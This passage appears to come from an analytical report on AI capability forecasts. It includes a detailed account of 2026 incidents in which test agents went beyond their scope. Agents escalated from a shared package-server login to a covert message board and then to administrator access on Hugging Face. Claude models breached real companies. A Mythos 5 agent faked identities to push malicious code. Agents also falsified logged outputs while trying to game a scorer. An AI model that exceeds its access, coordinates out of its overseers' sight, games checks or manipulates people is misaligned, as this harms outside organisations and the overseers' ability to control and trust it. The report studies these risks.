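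| Pimpale and colleagues | Same | RE-Bench: 1.0 around Dec 2026 | 1.13 by end of 2025 | Too slow by about a year |
| AI Futures Project | Apr 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI Futures Project | Same | 80% horizon during 2025 | 0.66 or 1.04 times the forecast pace | Too fast, or close |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Apr to May 2026 | Best 80% horizon: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 h 6 min by 8 May | Probably too slow |
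| Greenblatt | For 2026 | Speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.9 times on Anthropic's index | Too slow |

### What separated the hits from the misses

Wrong starting scores contributed to several of the errors. AI Digest gave its respondents an outdated figure for *Cybench*, and some of them used a figure for SWE-bench Verified that counted five attempts as one. The Forecasting Research Institute's baseline left out a model that Anthropic had already announced. These errors matter most in short forecasts. If the horizon doubles every four months, a starting value four months out of date is one doubling too low, and a one-year forecast covers only three doublings. A forecaster can correct such errors before fitting a trend by checking who measured the latest score, on which tasks and with how many attempts.

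New training methods are harder to allow for. The February 2025 formula, fitted mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning models, predicted progress that was too slow on two of three benchmarks. Adjusting is difficult even when such a shift is visible. On FrontierMath, people who answered before o3 missed its effect, and people who answered afterwards overestimated it. With Mythos Preview, the steepest fit overstated the acceleration, and treating the model as a single outlier understated it. In both cases, a forecast between the old trend and the latest jump would have been closest, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

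Extra spending at run time pushed scores up, since more attempts and longer runs rarely lower a score. A forecast that ignores spending will therefore tend to predict progress that is too slow, unless something else offsets the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling on scores probably offset it. Few solvable problems were left, and public agents had already gained much of the benefit of better tools.

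The evidence on how intuition compares with trends is mixed. The panel's figure of 3.4 hours was well below what the recent trend implied, and the trend has probably been more accurate. On *Cybench*, however, the fitted formula beat the survey by only four points. AISI also relied on a trend, and even its revised doubling time proved too long for the models that followed within months. Extrapolation keeps a forecaster from dismissing a test as too hard for AI, but it doesn't protect against a change in the trend.

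### Have forecasters underestimated cyber skills in particular?

The cyber forecasts in this record have mostly been too slow. The survey and the formula both underestimated scores on *Cybench*, AISI's fitted trend fell behind the models of spring 2026, and AISI did not expect any model released that year to solve its Zero Energy range. The two *Cybench* forecasts concern the same outcome, so these are three separate results. If forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction, all three would be too slow one time in eight. Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber rating, which it did.

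Points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, so it is fairer to compare the misses in odds. On *Cybench*, the actual odds of success were 2.8 times the odds that respondents had forecast. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they were 1.8 times as high. If respondents had started from the correct 45% on *Cybench* and expected the same growth, the figure there would also have been 1.8, so the larger miss is weak evidence of a special problem with cyber.

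Other skills also advanced faster than forecast. The formula's predicted date was a year too late for RE-Bench, the forecast for solving problems without written reasoning was at least a year too late, and Mythos Preview may have exceeded the worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI's models. The clearest cases of forecasts that predicted too much progress were on SWE-bench Verified. Some survey respondents, and probably *AI 2027*, started from o3's best-of-five score on that benchmark, and the same possible ceiling applied to all three forecasts. Without SWE-bench Verified, the contrast between cyber and other skills mostly disappears.

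Mythos Preview is some evidence of faster progress in cyber specifically. It was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch's cyber index, while Marcus described it as close to trend on the general index. A forecaster who had predicted its cyber skills from its general ability would have expected them later than they arrived. This is a single model, though, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only three months ahead on the cyber index.

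The record is therefore stronger evidence that forecasts since early 2025 have tended to underestimate the pace of progress in general than that they have done so only in cyber. Either tendency would make the dates for abuse forecast by the company with the coding agent too late. The company can allow for this by giving more probability to dates before its central estimate than the fitted interval does. The misses on *Cybench* and RE-Bench were about ten and twelve months, but both come from the same formula and the same period of change in training methods, so they are too little evidence to set a standard correction.

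## What agents did with real access in 2026

If an agent has broken into a company, such a break-in was feasible by that date, whatever the trend lines predicted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real organisations. AISI reported a simulated case in September. In all of these tests, the agents ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The last column of the table gives a published skill score for each model that has one.

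| When | Agents | Starting access | What they reached | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Test machine, internet left on by mistake | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | 48.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks |
| Same period | Mythos 5, one run | Same | 15 outside systems and a security company's credentials | 36.7% on CyScenarioBench |
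| Same period | Internal Anthropic model, one run | Same | One company's web application | None public |
| 8 to 13 July | Internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, about 700 agents | Isolated test machines, shared package server | Hugging Face's production systems and four private code repositories | Sol: 27% on CyScenarioBench |
| 25 to 28 July | Mythos 5, nine runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, one run | Test machine, internet left on deliberately | Real people and an open-source project; the main attack failed | As above |
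| Reported 28 September | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | Simulated targets outside its task | 59% on CyScenarioBench |

### From a package server to Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the largest case. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, which it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied agents with software packages, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking any other agent for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board.

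The message board is the clearest abuse of permissions among these cases. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to install software. Without exploiting any flaw, the agents used it to exchange information with other agents that OpenAI meant to isolate them from.

The agents then went beyond the access they had been given. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and on 26 June agents in a cyber test gained administrator rights over the server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, stopped giving the shared login to new tasks and tightened the server's settings. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 9 July agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They found login details that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left publicly exposed. From 11 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems, and in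 under 13 hours they went from one process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

The published scores do little to explain this attack, because the internal model carried out most of it. OpenAI describes that model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but trained for persistence and for working with other agents. One Sol agent repeated a break-in that another agent had already worked out, but Hugging Face's access controls stopped it from going much further.

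The agents broke in but did not achieve their aim. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks that were impossible to solve properly. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They did not need a general way around the scorer, and did not find one in the period METR examined.

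METR's account has limits too. Its investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read about 1,300 long transcripts. They could not run the internal model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

### Breaches that took little skill

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models to attack a fictional target and that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the internet connected. The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

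These breaches are weak evidence that an agent would knowingly defy the people it works for, because the models were following an instruction to attack and mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. For the same reason, they are good evidence of ability, since reluctance did little to hold the models back. When there were signs that a target was real, Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the internal model stopped.

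Opus 4.7's breach is the most useful one for setting a threshold. The model reached a real company's live data even though it trailed the leaders on the expert-level tasks reported by Digital Watch and was not among the models that had completed AISI's 32-step range. A forecaster who used completion of the range as the threshold would therefore have set it too high for at least one company.

Some of these targets were easy partly because the models could look for easy ones. Anthropic's internal model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. An agent that abuses its access at a particular company, however, has to deal with whatever defences that company has.

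### An attack that a maintainer stopped

AISI deliberately gave seven models open internet access so that they could download tools, and ran them 122 times on two simulated networks. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

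That failure is weak evidence about whether such an attack was feasible. At 95% confidence, one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%) and nine of Mythos 5's 43 (21%). The Mythos 5 rate probably overstates how often a fresh agent would start an attack, because most of the activity came from one agent that left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used.

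OpenAI notes that the prompt listed which networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. AISI found similar behaviour in runs without that mistake, and could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

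### Ability and inclination in one number

The share of runs in which an agent carries out an unsanctioned attack, r, combines two quantities:

r = t × s

Here t is the chance that the agent tries, and s is its chance of success if it does. Since t can't exceed 1, s must be at least r, the incident rate. The incident rate therefore sets a minimum for the agent's ability under the test conditions, but no maximum.

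AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services the target relies on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

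Astra's chance of success when it tried was therefore at least 29.2% in that simulation. The gap between the models is harder to interpret, because it could reflect ability, how often each model tried, or both. If both tried in 30% of runs, Sol succeeded in 21% of its tries and Astra in 97%, and ability explains the whole gap. If both succeeded whenever they tried, the gap exists only because Astra tried 4.6 times as often. Ability probably explains some of it, because Astra does much better on skill tests. For example, Astra solved 63% of the easiest of Irregular's challenges with real software and devices, while Sol solved 14%.

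OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company built the test after the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had also been trying to prevent this failure, so its training may have worked best in situations like those it tested. Another limitation, which OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, is that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

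Astra's 0% is encouraging about its inclination, but it gives no information about its ability, so a company can't conclude from such a result that the agent would fail if it tried.

The circumstances of a task can change t a great deal while s stays much the same. In July, OpenAI's agents were attempting a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. Instructions to stay within bounds presumably don't make a model worse at breaking into systems, so a company that gives its coding agent such instructions could see a hundredth as many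 incidents from an equally capable agent.

### Seven hundred agents and one agent

Benchmarks usually score one agent working alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR counted about 1,200 of them on the July message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

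Multiplying one agent's success rates across the steps would underestimate the group's chance of success, because one agent could spare the others a step. On 10 July, one agent posted 14 sets of working Hugging Face credentials, so no other agent had to find any. When the first method of getting data out of Hugging Face appeared on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to build on it.

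Another reason is that one agent's failure did little to set back the group. The earlier formula for guarded systems assumed that a noticed failure ends the agent's access. On the message board, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the result would help the others. Later agents could also use what earlier ones had found. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights over OpenAI's package server.

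METR's 11.3-hour horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore can't be used to estimate the longest operation that a group of Sol agents could carry out. The July attack on Hugging Face also isn't evidence that a single agent could have managed it. For a company with one coding agent, the ranges and Anthropic's breaches are closer comparisons. A company that runs hundreds of agents on a shared server has more reason to take the Hugging Face attack seriously.

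### Clean records that nobody had checked

Anthropic's earliest breaches date from April, but Anthropic found them only on 24 July, the day after it began its review. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not reached the third when it published. Until Anthropic found the breaches, those runs would have counted as part of a clean record.

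OpenAI had warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the package server as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. More cases emerged once people looked for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had found another case involving OpenAI.

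These delays affect the risk estimate of the company with the clean year, which lowered it from 10% to 2% by assuming an 80% chance that it would have discovered any abuse. If that chance was only 30%, a clean year lowers the estimate only to about 7%. The company can improve its chance of discovering abuse by reviewing its logs, as Anthropic did.

Reviewing logs works only if the logs are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified some recorded outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of these falsifications were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. METR says it could have missed more sophisticated falsification. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different logs or periods.

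### Which thresholds the agents passed

In 2025, agents could already misuse data they had access to, so the message board adds only an example of agents misusing a login they had been given.

The incidents provide more evidence about agents moving to another system. In the earlier example, an agent had a few attempts over several days and needed a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's agents began with an ordinary login, and by 26 June they had administrator rights over the server it belonged to. By 12 July they controlled parts of another company's production systems. The defences were at least as strong as in the example, since OpenAI had monitoring in place and describes the environments its agents attacked as hardened.

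The budget and the reliability don't match, however, because hundreds of agents worked on the attack for days and nobody knows how often a fresh group would succeed. Anthropic's count doesn't give a success rate either. Anthropic found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it was searching for breaches, and its count doesn't show how many other runs attempted one. The incidents therefore show that agents could move to other systems by the summer of 2026, but not that one agent could do so half the time, for which the evidence still comes from Mythos Preview's runs on AISI's range.

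It is less clear whether agents have met the threshold for an operation lasting weeks, but none has been shown to sustain one against people who know they are under attack. Agents misused the package server on and off from May to July, and returned within days after staff investigated and withdrew their access. But these were many separate runs with no common plan, and the staff did not yet understand what was happening. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran code there.

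### Whether anyone had dated it

None of the forecasts compared earlier predicted when agents would break into a real company. AISI, which had forecast cyber skills more carefully than most, wrote that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of its agents' behaviour.

Two assessments came close to predicting this but gave no date. In February 2026, OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity risk, a level that includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Its agents carried out such an operation five months later. METR judged a small rogue deployment plausible in its risk report for February and March. According to The Decoder, that report also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

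The incidents were a few successes among a very large number of runs, so they could happen well before the cyber trend predicted reliable success. AISI's February doubling time put 80% success at eight-hour tasks in September 2027, 14 months after the attack on Hugging Face. But if success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies about a 19% chance of success at an eight-hour task in September 2025. Ten independent attempts would then have had an 88% chance of at least one success, or somewhat less if the attempts tended to fail together.

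Testing the 2027 date would take repeated trials under fixed conditions, so the incidents can't confirm or refute it. They are evidence about an earlier date, when a first success became likely. In September 2025, a forecaster using the same figures would have concluded that agents could probably already break into a poorly defended company.
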